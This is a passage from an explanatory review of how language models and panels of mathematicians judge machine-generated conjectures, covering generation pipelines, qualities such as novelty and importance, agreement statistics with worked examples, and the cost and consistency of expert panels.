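# Language models and mathematicians as judges of machine-generated conjectures

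## Background: machine-generated conjectures, their judges and measures of agreement

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that someone puts forward as true and that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Mathematicians long wrote conjectures one at a time, but programs now write them by the thousand. Many of these are false, already known or dull, so somebody has to decide which ones deserve attention before anyone starts on a proof. At present, two kinds of judge do this, panels and model judges. A panel is a group of mathematicians who rate the same conjectures, ideally without seeing each other's ratings. A model judge is a language model that researchers ask to rate or compare conjectures.

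### How programs produce conjectures

One route starts from formal mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check line by line, and Mathlib is its main library. Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, took 40 Mathlib files and asked OpenAI's o3 model for as many new theorems as possible that resembled those in each file without repeating them. The model wrote only the statements. Ordinary rule-based code added the surrounding declarations, because a model that writes the whole file often cites libraries and lemmas that do not exist. Statements that were well formed and new then became the seed for another round, up to fifteen times. A typical product is this one, from topology:

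> The closure of a pre-open set is semi-open.

A set is pre-open if it lies inside the interior of its closure, and semi-open if it lies inside the closure of its interior. The statement is true, and Onda and colleagues call it straightforward to prove.

The other route starts from research papers. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, gave a Claude model one seed paper, tools for searching the literature and running computations, a budget of seven dollars and a time limit of one hour, and asked for a single new conjecture of at most 300 words. One seed paper concerned Wythoff Nim, in which two players take turns removing tokens from two piles, either any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The paper proves that if finitely many positions are arbitrarily relabeled as wins or losses, the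 losing positions far out only shift. The model followed references to an older theorem about a wider family of games, two citation steps away, and proposed a single statement that would cover both results. Judging this conjecture requires knowledge of the literature on such games.

### Why choosing has become the bottleneck

Large numbers of conjectures mattered less when proofs were rare, but proofs are no longer rare. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function that governs how the primes are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct within a day.

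In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao describes a shift from proof scarcity to proof abundance. In a post of September 2026, he wrote that finding a promising problem is now "the scarce and precious resource", and that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off enough AI effort to overwhelm it. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, writes that selection becomes the bottleneck as generation becomes easier. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to the habit of asking what will happen to mathematics because it turns mathematicians into spectators. Scott Aaronson, who hosts the essay, describes its theme as a last stronghold for people, that of imposing their will about which mathematics is interesting.

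The 40 files in the Lean experiment yielded 3,776 conjectures that passed every automatic check. Mathlib has about 6,000 files, so at the same yield the whole library would give about 566,000. A mathematician who spent ten minutes on each would need about 47 working years.

### Five qualities that a judge may be asked about

The question of whether a conjecture is "good" combines several questions, about its truth, novelty, difficulty, interest and importance. While a statement is still a conjecture, a judge can assess only its plausibility, meaning how likely it seems to be true on present evidence. A conjecture is novel if nobody has already stated or settled it and it does not follow at once from known results. Its difficulty is the amount of work and new ideas needed to settle it. Its interest is how much a mathematician wants to know whether it is true. Its importance, which many studies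 call significance, is how much settling it would advance its field. Because a refutation settles a conjecture as well as a proof does, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECA*, want their conjecture-writing agents to produce statements that are valuable whether proved or refuted.

For any two of these qualities, a statement can have one and lack the other. The table gives an example for each of the ten pairs. Some examples are established theorems, because the answers for those are known. Several rows use ideas from Gangloff: the dull generalization, the useful reformulation, the long routine computation, and Euclid's short proof.

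| Has | Lacks | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Novelty | The union of two semi-open sets is semi-open |
| Truth | Difficulty | The closure of a pre-open set is semi-open |
| Truth | Interest | A correct claim about the millionth digit of √2 |
| Importance | Truth | Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in 2026 |
| Novelty | Difficulty | The sum of two forty-digit numbers that nobody has added before |
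| Novelty | Interest | A known theorem about pairs, restated for 17-tuples, where the old proof still works |
| Importance | Novelty | A reformulation that adds no new fact and shortens many later proofs |
| Difficulty | Interest | The exact number of primes below an arbitrary thirty-digit number, a huge computation by a known method |
| Importance | Difficulty | There are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved in a few lines |
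| Interest | Importance | Starting from 196 and repeatedly adding the number to its own reversal never gives a palindrome |

A single score doesn't show which qualities of a conjecture the judge responded to. Kambhamettu and colleagues therefore made their model referee give separate verdicts and support each favourable one with specific evidence. To call a conjecture plausible, the referee must list the special cases it checked. To call it new, the referee must cite the closest earlier results and explain how the conjecture goes beyond them. To call it not easy, it must record an attempted proof and where the attempt got stuck. To call it significant, it must explain what we would learn from settling it. The referee must also judge whether the conjecture is clear, because a statement that can mean two things has no definite truth or importance.

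### What a machine can check

The easiest way to test whether a conjecture is true is to search for counterexamples. In a 2024 experiment, summarized in *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026), Chuharski, Collins and Meringolo had language models write conjectures about soluble groups (a class of algebraic structures) and code to test them. The models wrote 792 conjectures, of which about 420 were distinct, and only 40 were left without a counterexample after the tests.

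Surviving such a search says nothing about cases outside it. Das's own system, HypothesiX, which runs on GPT-5, produced 78 conjectures about prime numbers. One of them bounds the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13:

$$\pi_2(x) \le B_Q(x) + 2$$

for every x ≥ 7 and every Q that is divisible by 6 and by no square larger than 1. Here π₂(x) is the number of primes p up to x for which p + 2 is also prime. To get B_Q(x), sort the primes up to x by their remainder on division by Q. Keep each remainder r for which neither r nor r + 2 shares a factor with Q, take the smaller of the two counts for r and r + 2, and add these up. Das checked Q = 30 and Q = 210 for x up to a million, found no exception, and wrote that current methods fall short of a proof. But the statement is false. Take Q = 2·3·5·7·11·13 = 30,030 and x = 13. Every prime up to 13 divides Q, so B_Q(13) = 0, while 3, 5 and 11 each begin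 a twin pair. The inequality would need 3 ≤ 2.

Automatic provers test conjectures by trying to prove them. Onda and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model, 128 times on each of 192 generated conjectures in topology, and it proved 47. The other 145 may be false or too hard for that prover. Stronger provers leave fewer conjectures unproved, but a formal statement may still not mean what its readers think. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems in Lean, therefore includes easy special cases of its open problems. If a program disproves an easy case known to be true, a definition is probably wrong. Newly generated conjectures also lack the careful vetting that experts in Lean and number theory gave Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities list that vetting first among their grounds for confidence.

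Novelty also has a partial test that takes little effort. Lean's `exact?` command searches for a theorem that immediately proves a given statement. Onda and colleagues ran it against both Lean's library, Mathlib, and their system's earlier output, then used `aesop`, a general-purpose proof routine, to remove trivial statements. Of 12,289 generated statements, 10,950 were grammatical Lean, 4,130 of those were new, and `aesop` failed to prove 3,776 of the new ones. Repetition was by far the most common fault. However, "new" here means new to Mathlib, and one of the results that Onda and colleagues single out, the one about unions of semi-open sets, has been known to topologists since the 1960s. A literature search covers more results. The referee of Kambhamettu and colleagues, for example, looks for a conjecture's key formula in papers that cite the seed paper. Such a search can still miss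 a result published in other words.

Difficulty is harder to measure. A statement does not have to be very hard for `aesop` to fail to prove it, and Gangloff remarks that a prover may struggle as much because of its own weaknesses as because of the theorem. A better prover would not give a fixed scale either. Tao sees no clear frontier between problems that AI can and cannot solve, partly because the technology changes so fast and partly because companies do not disclose their failures. A difficulty score based on failed proof attempts therefore needs to include the date of those attempts.

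No program has a ground-truth test for whether a conjecture is interesting or important. Das proposes a numerical proxy for non-triviality. It represents known conjectures as points in a space of text features and measures how far a new statement lies from that cluster, relative to the cluster's spread. A high score shows that a statement is unusual, but garbled statements are unusual too, and Das suggests using the same score to warn of errors. Das concedes that assessing novelty and significance often still requires people. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) describes another generator, which screens its drafts for "foundationality", novelty and potential significance before it runs `exact?` and `aesop`. The screening for significance is a judgment, even when the result is a number. In the slides for *Math 2.0* (2026), Tao contrasts mathematicians' broad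 consensus on what counts as a correct proof with their disagreements about what is interesting or fruitful.

### Standards to check a judge against

There is no ground truth for how interesting a conjecture is, so researchers compare judges with some record of what mathematicians value. The most direct method is to ask mathematicians to rate conjectures. These ratings can cover unproved conjectures, separate interest from importance, and include reasons. However, Gangloff argues that they come in small samples and answer a question the researcher chose. A mathematician can also give a conjecture 8 out of 10 and never think about it again, and experts often disagree with each other.

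Gangloff prefers to look at the results people single out as they work. Contributors to Mathlib list the main results at the top of a file, curators compile lists of great theorems, and authors choose what to state in an introduction. There are thousands of these choices, and none were made for a study. But they also reflect things besides interest. A well-known author's theorem is more likely to get a name than an equally good one by an obscure author, and a curriculum may include a result because it is easy to teach. A fine lemma deep inside a long proof may go unnoticed. The record also omits the reasons for each choice.

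Later citations have the advantage of coming from other people, who cite a result because they use it in their own work. They are also biased towards visible authors, and they have a further bias of their own, because a technical lemma that many proofs need will be cited often even if nobody finds it interesting.

One can also judge a conjecture by what later comes of it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao follows a solved problem from a proof to a checked proof, a clear exposition, acceptance by other mathematicians, and finally its proper form in the textbooks. Tao calls this last stage the slowest and the most valuable. Judging by consequences is probably the closest standard to what people mean by importance, and the least usable, because a generator needs a judgment right away. It also can't be applied to conjectures that everybody ignored, however good, because they have no consequences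 to measure. Kambhamettu and colleagues say that their own evaluation is a measure of assessed quality and preference, not of eventual mathematical value.

Only stated ratings can be used for a new conjecture that has no proof yet. Lists of main results and citations of theorems mostly concern statements that already have proofs, and people may have admired the proof rather than the statement. These lists and citations are therefore weaker evidence about unproved statements.

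### Measuring agreement

Judges can rate conjectures individually or compare them in pairs. An absolute rating scores one conjecture on a fixed scale, such as Gangloff's, which runs from 0 for a routine technical lemma to 9 for a famous landmark theorem. In a pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two conjectures. Ratings require fewer judgments and allow comparisons between conjectures that no judge saw side by side, but one judge's 7 may be another's 5. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem of scale, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of conjectures. Ten conjectures make 45 pairs, and the 3,776 surviving conjectures of the Lean experiment make about seven million.

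Suppose a panel and a model judge each rate how interesting ten conjectures are, on a scale from 0 to 10. The panel is split into two equal halves, and its rating of each conjecture is the average of the two halves' ratings. All the numbers are invented.

| Conjecture | Half 1 | Half 2 | Whole panel | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
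| D | 7 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| F | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| G | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| H | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| I | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| J | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Write p for the panel's ratings, m for the model's, and a bar for an average:

$$r = \frac{\sum (p-\bar p)(m-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum (p-\bar p)^2 \, \sum (m-\bar m)^2}}$$

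Both averages are 5. The products in the numerator add up to 42 and each sum of squares is 60, so r = 42/60 = 0.70. If only the order of the ratings matters, we can replace them with ranks and compute Spearman's correlation, which is 0.72 here. Treated as pairwise comparisons, the same data give 43 pairs without a tie, and the two judges put 33 of them (77%) in the same order.

R² is the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for. When a straight line is fitted between the two sets, R² is the square of the correlation, here 0.49. Some studies instead treat the model's ratings as direct predictions of the panel's and calculate R² as one minus the ratio of their total squared error to the panel's total variation, here 1 − 36/60 = 0.40. The difference matters when a judge consistently rates too high. Adding two points to every model rating leaves the correlation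 at 0.70 but lowers the second kind of R² to −0.27, which is worse than guessing the panel's average every time.

Whether a correlation of 0.70 is good depends on how well people agree among themselves. The noise ceiling is the agreement between two halves of a human group, used as a guide to how well any judge can be expected to match the group. Here the halves correlate at 50/70 = 0.71, close to the model's 0.70, but this comparison slightly overstates how well the model does because each half is noisier than the whole panel. The usual correction, the Spearman–Brown formula 2r/(1 + r), puts the reliability of the whole panel at 0.83. A judge that knew the average opinion of an unlimited number of such mathematicians would correlate with this panel at about √0.83, or 0.91. Studies differ in which of these figures they report as the ceiling, and a model can exceed the uncorrected one without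 being better than people.

Often the standard is a yes or no, such as whether a theorem appears on someone's list. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen selected item above a randomly chosen unselected one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the panel selects the conjectures it rated 6 or higher (A, B, C and D), pairing each with each of the other six makes 24 pairs. The model ranks B and D above all six unselected conjectures, A above five and C above three, so it orders 20 of the 24 pairs correctly and the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the items, not on how many the model would have selected.

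Cohen's kappa compares two sets of yes-or-no decisions. It takes the observed agreement and subtracts what chance alone would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the model also selects everything it rated 6 or higher, namely A, B, D and E, the two judges agree on eight of the ten conjectures and differ on C and E, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.80. Each selects four of the ten, so two judges choosing at random at that rate would agree with probability p_e = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Kappa is 0.28/0.48 = 0.58. If each judge instead selected only one conjecture, and not the same one, they would still agree on eight of the ten, but the agreement expected by chance would be 0.82 and kappa would fall to −0.11. Because judges reject most conjectures, raw percentages of agreement make almost any judge look better than it is.

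Ten conjectures are also far too few. A correlation of 0.70 on ten items has a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.92, so the judge could be anywhere from nearly useless to excellent.

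## Asking mathematicians: what a panel costs and how consistent it is

Journals have long relied on mathematicians to judge importance. Greiffenhagen, whose study of mathematical peer review draws on 95 interviews with journal editors, names a paper's correctness and the significance of its results as the two main considerations in a decision to publish. A panel on machine-generated conjectures judges only significance, but it has less to go on. Its members see a bare statement that perhaps nobody has ever cared about, without the introduction in which an author would explain to a referee why the result matters.

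Most of the evidence on how much mathematicians agree, and on what a panel costs, comes from work on proofs and known theorems, so it bears on conjectures only indirectly. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe one of the most careful panels so far, in which 30 mathematicians graded AI-written proofs of ten unpublished research results. They say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to test whether AI can produce interesting new conjectures.

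### Finding people who can judge

How hard or important a statement looks depends on what the reader already knows. One First Proof problem, on the symmetries of infinite structures, came from the logicians Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński, who needed several days to find the answer. A referee said that an expert who knew certain recent papers could have solved it in a few hours. If specialists differ this much about a problem's difficulty, the opinion of a mathematician from another field, such as topology, would be of very little use.

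Abouzaid and colleagues asked each problem's author to suggest referees, and needed several rounds of invitations to get three per problem. A generated conjecture has no author to ask, so the organizer must first work out which subfield it belongs to. Some conjectures will fall between two subfields and have no natural judges.

In a small subfield, the best judge may also have a stake in the answer. One First Proof problem was a variant of a theorem about Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had published in 2025. After noticing that an AI solution cited older papers on the subject, a referee wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not [cited]". Abouzaid and colleagues observe that readers can deduce who the referee was. The complaint was fair, but it shows that neutral experts may be scarce. A panelist could similarly favour a conjecture because it would make their own theorem more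 useful.

Recruitment is easier if more people count as experts. In *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024) planned a series of surveys on what makes a geometric theorem interesting. Respondents can be schoolteachers from primary level upward or university researchers. The surveys are limited to geometry because covering all of mathematics might require too many experts and produce too many divergent ideas. The first invitations went to the project's own steering committee and to authors at a conference on automated deduction in geometry, who are not typical geometers. The mix of respondents also affects what the answers mean. Quaresma and colleagues note that a theorem may be interesting for a "local" reason, such as its place in a current lesson, or a "global" one, such as its role in mathematics.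 A teacher's local reason is valid, but it is little help in deciding whether a research group should spend a month on a conjecture.

### Hiding the source, and hiding the other judges

*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021) reports interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments. The interviewers said that some arguments came from colleagues and others from undergraduates, and they varied the supposed author of the same argument. Most of the mathematicians accepted an argument when they thought a colleague had written it, but were more critical of the same text when they thought it came from a student. The sample is small, but the wording cannot explain the difference because it was identical in both cases. The label "generated by AI" is likely to have a similar effect, in one direction or the other.

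Abouzaid and colleagues gave the AI solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so referees didn't know which system had written which proof, but they still knew that they were grading machine-written proofs. To find out whether a panel undervalues machine-generated conjectures, an organizer has to remove the labels, mix in conjectures by people, and make the two kinds look alike in notation, length and amount of explanation.

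Making a conjecture readable without its source paper requires rewriting it, which can bias a panel's ratings. Son, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RESEARCHMATH-14K*, collected 14,056 research problems from papers, web pages and workshop notes, and had a language model add the definitions and hypotheses that the sources took for granted. The average statement grew from 290 characters to 1,192. The rewritten problems are self-contained, but if a model adds a helpful remark about motivation to one conjecture and not to another, the panel will partly be rating the remark.

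Panelists also need to judge independently of one another. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein report an experiment in which mathematicians' aesthetic judgements of proofs tended to move toward the judgements of others. If ten panelists follow one outspoken colleague, their ratings contain about as much information as a single rating. The First Proof referees worked in the same place for two days. They could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but had to reach their own verdicts. Collecting all the scores before any discussion is simpler and easier to enforce.

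### Wording the question

Small changes in wording can greatly affect how consistent the answers are. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) needed a short questionnaire with four adjectives for each quality of a proof. In a pilot with 53 mathematicians, the adjectives for usefulness were "applicable", "efficient", "informative" and "practical". Their internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was only 0.485, below the usual minimum of 0.7. When Inglis and Aberdein replaced "efficient" with "useful" and asked 53 other mathematicians, alpha rose to 0.832. Some of the gain may come from the change of people, but "efficient" does seem to have meant something else to the first group, which asking only "How efficient is this proof?" would not have revealed.

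Rating scales have a similar problem when their endpoints depend on what each participant has seen. The questionnaire in *A Matter of Interest* (2025), a study of contest problems, asks participants to rate four problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists on a scale from 0, the least interesting problem they have ever seen, to 7, the most interesting. A newcomer and a veteran coach can enjoy a problem equally and give it different ratings. Before the ratings, the questionnaire also asks which factors generally make a problem interesting, which may prompt participants to look for those factors.

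Abouzaid and colleagues faced the same difficulty when referees asked where "minor revisions" ended and "major revisions" began. They replaced the adjectives with a practical test. Revisions were minor if the referee was so confident that a competent mathematician could repair the error that nobody would need to check the repair. A panel on conjectures could likewise ask "Would you read a ten-page paper that settled this?" to judge interest, and "Which results in your field would change if someone settled this?" to judge importance. Both are easier to answer consistently than "How good is this conjecture?"

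### Declining to judge and giving reasons

Panelists need a way to say that they know too little about a conjecture to rate it. Without one, most will pick a number near the middle, which works against specialized conjectures. If a specialist gives a conjecture 9 out of 10 and two colleagues who don't understand it give it 5, its average is 6.3, and it ranks below a conjecture that all three understood and rated 7. The neutral option on an ordinary questionnaire causes the same confusion, because "neither accurate nor inaccurate" can mean either that the respondent chose a middle rating after consideration or that they had no opinion.

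If panelists decline 40% of the conjectures they receive, the organizer must send five requests to get three usable ratings. The missing ratings also aren't random. Son and colleagues gave each of four mathematics PhD students about 1,000 problems and asked them to review those they felt familiar enough to judge. In 83.3% of the 138 reviews, the student gave full marks for clarity on all five questions. But a student who finds a problem hard to follow may well skip it, so the true share of clear statements could be lower. The students' specialties were number theory and arithmetic geometry, algebraic geometry, topology and dynamics. None specialized in mathematical physics or combinatorics, which together make up more than a quarter of the collection.

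Written reasons help an organizer interpret the scores, because a 3 out of 5 could reflect either a specific defect or a suggestion about presentation. Son and colleagues required a written opinion with every review and a separate note on errors, even if there were none. The students raised points in 19 reviews. Five of these described specific defects that could mislead or block a reader, while the other 14 mainly suggested better notation or presentation.

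Reasons for judgments of interest are harder to get. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) collects mathematicians' remarks about their taste, including Henri Poincaré's statement in 1908 that the rules guiding the choice of good ideas "are felt rather than formulated". A panelist who has to explain a feeling may write down whatever sounds respectable. For example, a panelist might cite simplicity, because a long tradition holds that mathematical beauty consists in it. But Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty is not simplicity*, compared the adjectives that mathematicians applied to particular proofs and found that "beautiful" and "simple" were almost entirely unrelated.

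Quaresma and colleagues split the work between two groups. Their first survey asks people to recall an occasion when they called a geometric theorem interesting, then to list five interesting and five uninteresting theorems and describe each with at least five adjectives. The researchers planned to extract a list of characteristics from the answers and assign them weights. A second survey would show theorems to different experts, ask whether each is interesting, and then ask how strongly they agree that the reason is characteristic A, B, C and so on. Asking open questions first is sensible because the list then comes from mathematicians rather than a programmer. The second survey has a weakness, since a person who has just answered "yes" will find it easy to agree with any flattering reason. People also tend to list famous theorems when asked for interesting ones, but new conjectures are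 not famous.

Quaresma and colleagues argue for surveying people because the existing numerical measures of interest are ad hoc and nobody has validated them with experts. They also give a weaker argument, a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every theorem-producing program, whether it produces interesting theorems. The proof applies Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. The proof leaves open whether an algorithm can judge if a single statement is interesting. Rice's theorem also rules out an algorithm that decides, for every program, whether it will ever print "2 + 2 = 4", although anyone can recognize that sentence on sight.

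### How far mathematicians agree

Inglis and Aberdein borrowed a method from the psychology of personality. They asked a large group of mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each adjective in a long list described it. Adjectives whose ratings were correlated formed four groups: aesthetics ("ingenious", "striking"), intricacy ("dense", "difficult"), utility ("useful", "applicable") and precision ("rigorous", "careful"). Each participant chose their own proof, so this first study could not show whether mathematicians agree about the same proof.

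Inglis and Aberdein gave every participant the same proof. The theorem, due to Sylvester and Gallai, says that if finitely many points in the plane don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof pairs each line through at least two of the points with each point not on it, then picks the pair with the smallest distance. If that line contained three of the points, there would be a closer pair, which is impossible. The argument takes one paragraph and comes from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of proofs chosen for their perfection, whose editors call this one "simply the best".

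The 112 participants included 47 PhD students, 12 postdocs and 52 faculty members, and 83% worked in pure mathematics. Each rated the proof on twenty adjectives, from which Inglis and Aberdein calculated a score from 4 to 20 for each of the four qualities. Scores varied widely on all four. On aesthetics, 60.4% of participants rated this famous proof below the midpoint and 31.5% rated it above. A cluster analysis suggested three groups. The largest, with 51 people, found the proof beautiful, precise, useful and not intricate. Another 25 found it useful but rated it low on everything else, and the remaining 36 rated it low on all four qualities, especially aesthetics. Neither research area nor career stage predicted which group a participant was in.

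Careless answers probably don't explain the disagreement, because each person's opinions were coherent. The internal consistency of the aesthetic adjectives was 0.877, so a person who called the proof ingenious usually also called it striking. But the study used only one proof, so it can't show whether the same people would rank several proofs differently. They might not, since a strict marker and a generous one can give different scores to every item and still agree about which is best.

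Studies in which people compare items have found much more agreement. In *Do mathematicians agree about mathematical beauty?*, Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2024) used comparative judgement, in which participants choose between items instead of scoring them. They found agreement about beauty both within and across groups of British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) used the same method to ask 38 mathematicians about the explanatory value of several proofs of one proposition, and found an extremely high level of agreement. Inglis co-authored both studies, so the difference in findings does not reflect a dispute between rival research groups. Most likely, mathematicians largely agree on how to rank items but agree much less on how high an item must rank to count as "beautiful". This favours using pairwise comparisons for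 a panel, or at least adjusting scores for each panelist's strictness.

None of these studies involved conjectures, and proofs may be a poor substitute for them. In another remark collected in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, the mathematics educator Tony Gardiner says that theorems aren't usually beautiful and that "It's the ideas and proofs that appeal." Since a conjecture has no proof, panelists might disagree less about it because they have less to react to. Or they might disagree more because each has to imagine what a proof would bring.

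The geometry surveys are a little closer to judging conjectures because they concern statements, but all the statements are theorems. Quaresma and Graziani published their analysis in 2026 as *Towards a structural analysis of interesting geometric theorems*. Gangloff cites it when suggesting that experts rate matched pairs of results directly, to complement counts of which theorems people list or name.

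Panels of mathematicians sometimes disagree even about correctness, despite their reputation for unanimity on it. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was valid and found substantial disagreement. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The participants strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, which they themselves regarded as atypical. Machine-generated conjectures may be atypical too, in which case agreement on textbook material will overstate how much a panel can agree on them.

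### A comparison from peer review

The best-known experiment on the consistency of expert selection comes from machine learning. In 2014, the organizers of the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same 166 submissions. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. The raw agreement is 74%, but chance would give 61%, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

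Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, returned to the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They attribute half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion. The scores correlated with citations seven years later for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. They conclude that the process identified poor papers well but good papers badly.

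These reviewers judged whole papers, with experiments and explanations, and each committee's decision combined several opinions, so individual judgements of one-line conjectures are unlikely to be more consistent. If the pattern carries over, a panel will be more useful for discarding the worst half of a list than for finding the best conjecture.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

The usual remedy for inconsistent judges is to use more of them. The Spearman–Brown formula extends from two halves of a panel to any number of experts. If the ratings of two single experts correlate at r, the average of k experts has reliability

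$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The formula follows from treating each rating as the sum of a part that all the experts share and a part that belongs to one expert on one occasion. If the ratings are scaled so that their total variance is 1, the shared part has variance r and the individual part has variance 1 − r. Averaging the ratings of k experts leaves the shared part unchanged and, if the individual parts are independent, divides the individual variance by k. The reliability of the average is the shared part's fraction of the remaining variance, r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the formula.

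In InsightPro, single experts' ratings correlate at r = 0.57. At that level, the average rating of three experts has a reliability of 1.71/2.14, or about 0.80, and the average of five has a reliability of 2.85/3.28, or about 0.87. The table also includes a more pessimistic case, with a correlation of 0.30, and shows the cost of rating 1,000 conjectures at $26 a rating, the price Son and colleagues paid.

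| Experts per conjecture | Reliability if r = 0.57 | Reliability if r = 0.30 | Cost for 1,000 conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.30 | $26,000 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.56 | $78,000 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.68 | $130,000 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.81 | $260,000 |

The first few extra experts help most. When r is 0.57, going from one expert to three raises the panel's reliability by 0.23, while going from five to ten raises it by only 0.06. In the pessimistic case, where experts agree less, a panel needs ten experts to be as reliable as a panel of three when r is 0.57.

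The formula also shows that the average ratings of two groups can agree closely even when individual members disagree a lot. If 38 mathematicians are split into two groups of 19 and individuals' ratings correlate at only 0.30, the groups' average ratings will still correlate at 5.7/6.4, or 0.89. A panel of three will be much less consistent than a panel of 38.

Averaging reduces errors that are independent from one expert to the next, such as a misreading, a bad mood or a hasty click, but not errors that the experts have in common. As an invented example, suppose that of the shared variance of 0.57, 0.40 reflects the real importance of the conjectures and 0.17 reflects an unrelated prejudice of the whole panel, perhaps a fondness for fashionable vocabulary. A single expert's rating then correlates with real importance at √0.40, or 0.63, and the average of five experts at 0.78. The average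 of an unlimited number of experts would reach only √(0.40/0.57), or 0.84. It would be perfectly reliable but would still contain the shared prejudice. The remedy is to recruit people who don't share the prejudice, for instance from another school or a neighbouring field.

Differences of taste cause the opposite problem, because averaging removes them from the score even though they aren't errors. In the Sylvester–Gallai study, 51 people admired the proof and 36 were especially cold toward its aesthetics, so an average would describe neither group. A conjecture that half the panel rates 9 and half rates 1 gets a 5, the same as one that everybody finds tolerable, but the first has people eager to work on it. Gangloff's finding that individual authors have small but stable tastes in the results they highlight suggests that some of this variation is lasting. An organizer can preserve it by reporting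 the spread of the ratings as well as the mean. To tell taste from noise, the organizer can have panelists rate some of the same conjectures again a few weeks later, since a lasting preference will reappear but a slip probably won't.

### What it costs

The 138 reviews by the four PhD students cost $3,588, or $26 each. At that rate, three reviews each for 1,000 conjectures would cost $78,000. Reviewing the 3,776 conjectures that passed the automatic checks in the Lean experiment of Onda and colleagues in the same way would cost about $295,000, and reviewing the 566,000 that the whole library might yield would cost about $44 million. Three reviews of one conjecture cost $78, about eleven times the $7 that Kambhamettu and colleagues allowed for generating it.

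The $26 paid for a fairly light task. The students worked on real research problems, most of them still open, but checked only whether each statement was complete in its notation, terminology, assumptions, goal and references. They could do this largely from the statement itself. To judge importance, a panelist must know what else is true in the area, find out whether somebody has already settled the conjecture under a different wording, and think about what would follow from an answer. Fewer people can do this, many of them are senior, and each conjecture takes longer. If each judgment took an hour of an expert's time at $100, judging the same 1,000 conjectures would cost $300,000.

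First Proof shows how much time serious judging can take. Its 30 referees met at Harvard for two days to grade 39 solutions, with two or three referees per solution. That is about 60 days of work, or a day and a half per solution, not counting the editors' work. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems tested, produced answers to all ten problems for $117. Abouzaid and colleagues gave each referee what they call modest research funding, which came from donations by AI companies. In Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, called grading an AI-generated solution "kind of a painful, thankless task".

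A proof of up to twelve pages takes far longer to read than a conjecture, so a day and a half is too high an estimate for rating importance. But mathematicians' willingness to take part may be a tighter limit than money. Referees came to First Proof because the problems were from colleagues and the results would be public. The same people seem less likely to give up two days every month to read mostly dull statements. This is a strong reason to show panelists only part of a list, after a cheaper judge has filtered it.

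### First impressions and later results

Even a reliable average of five independent experts' judgments is an average of first impressions. The best evidence on how well such impressions hold up comes from research ideas in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text.

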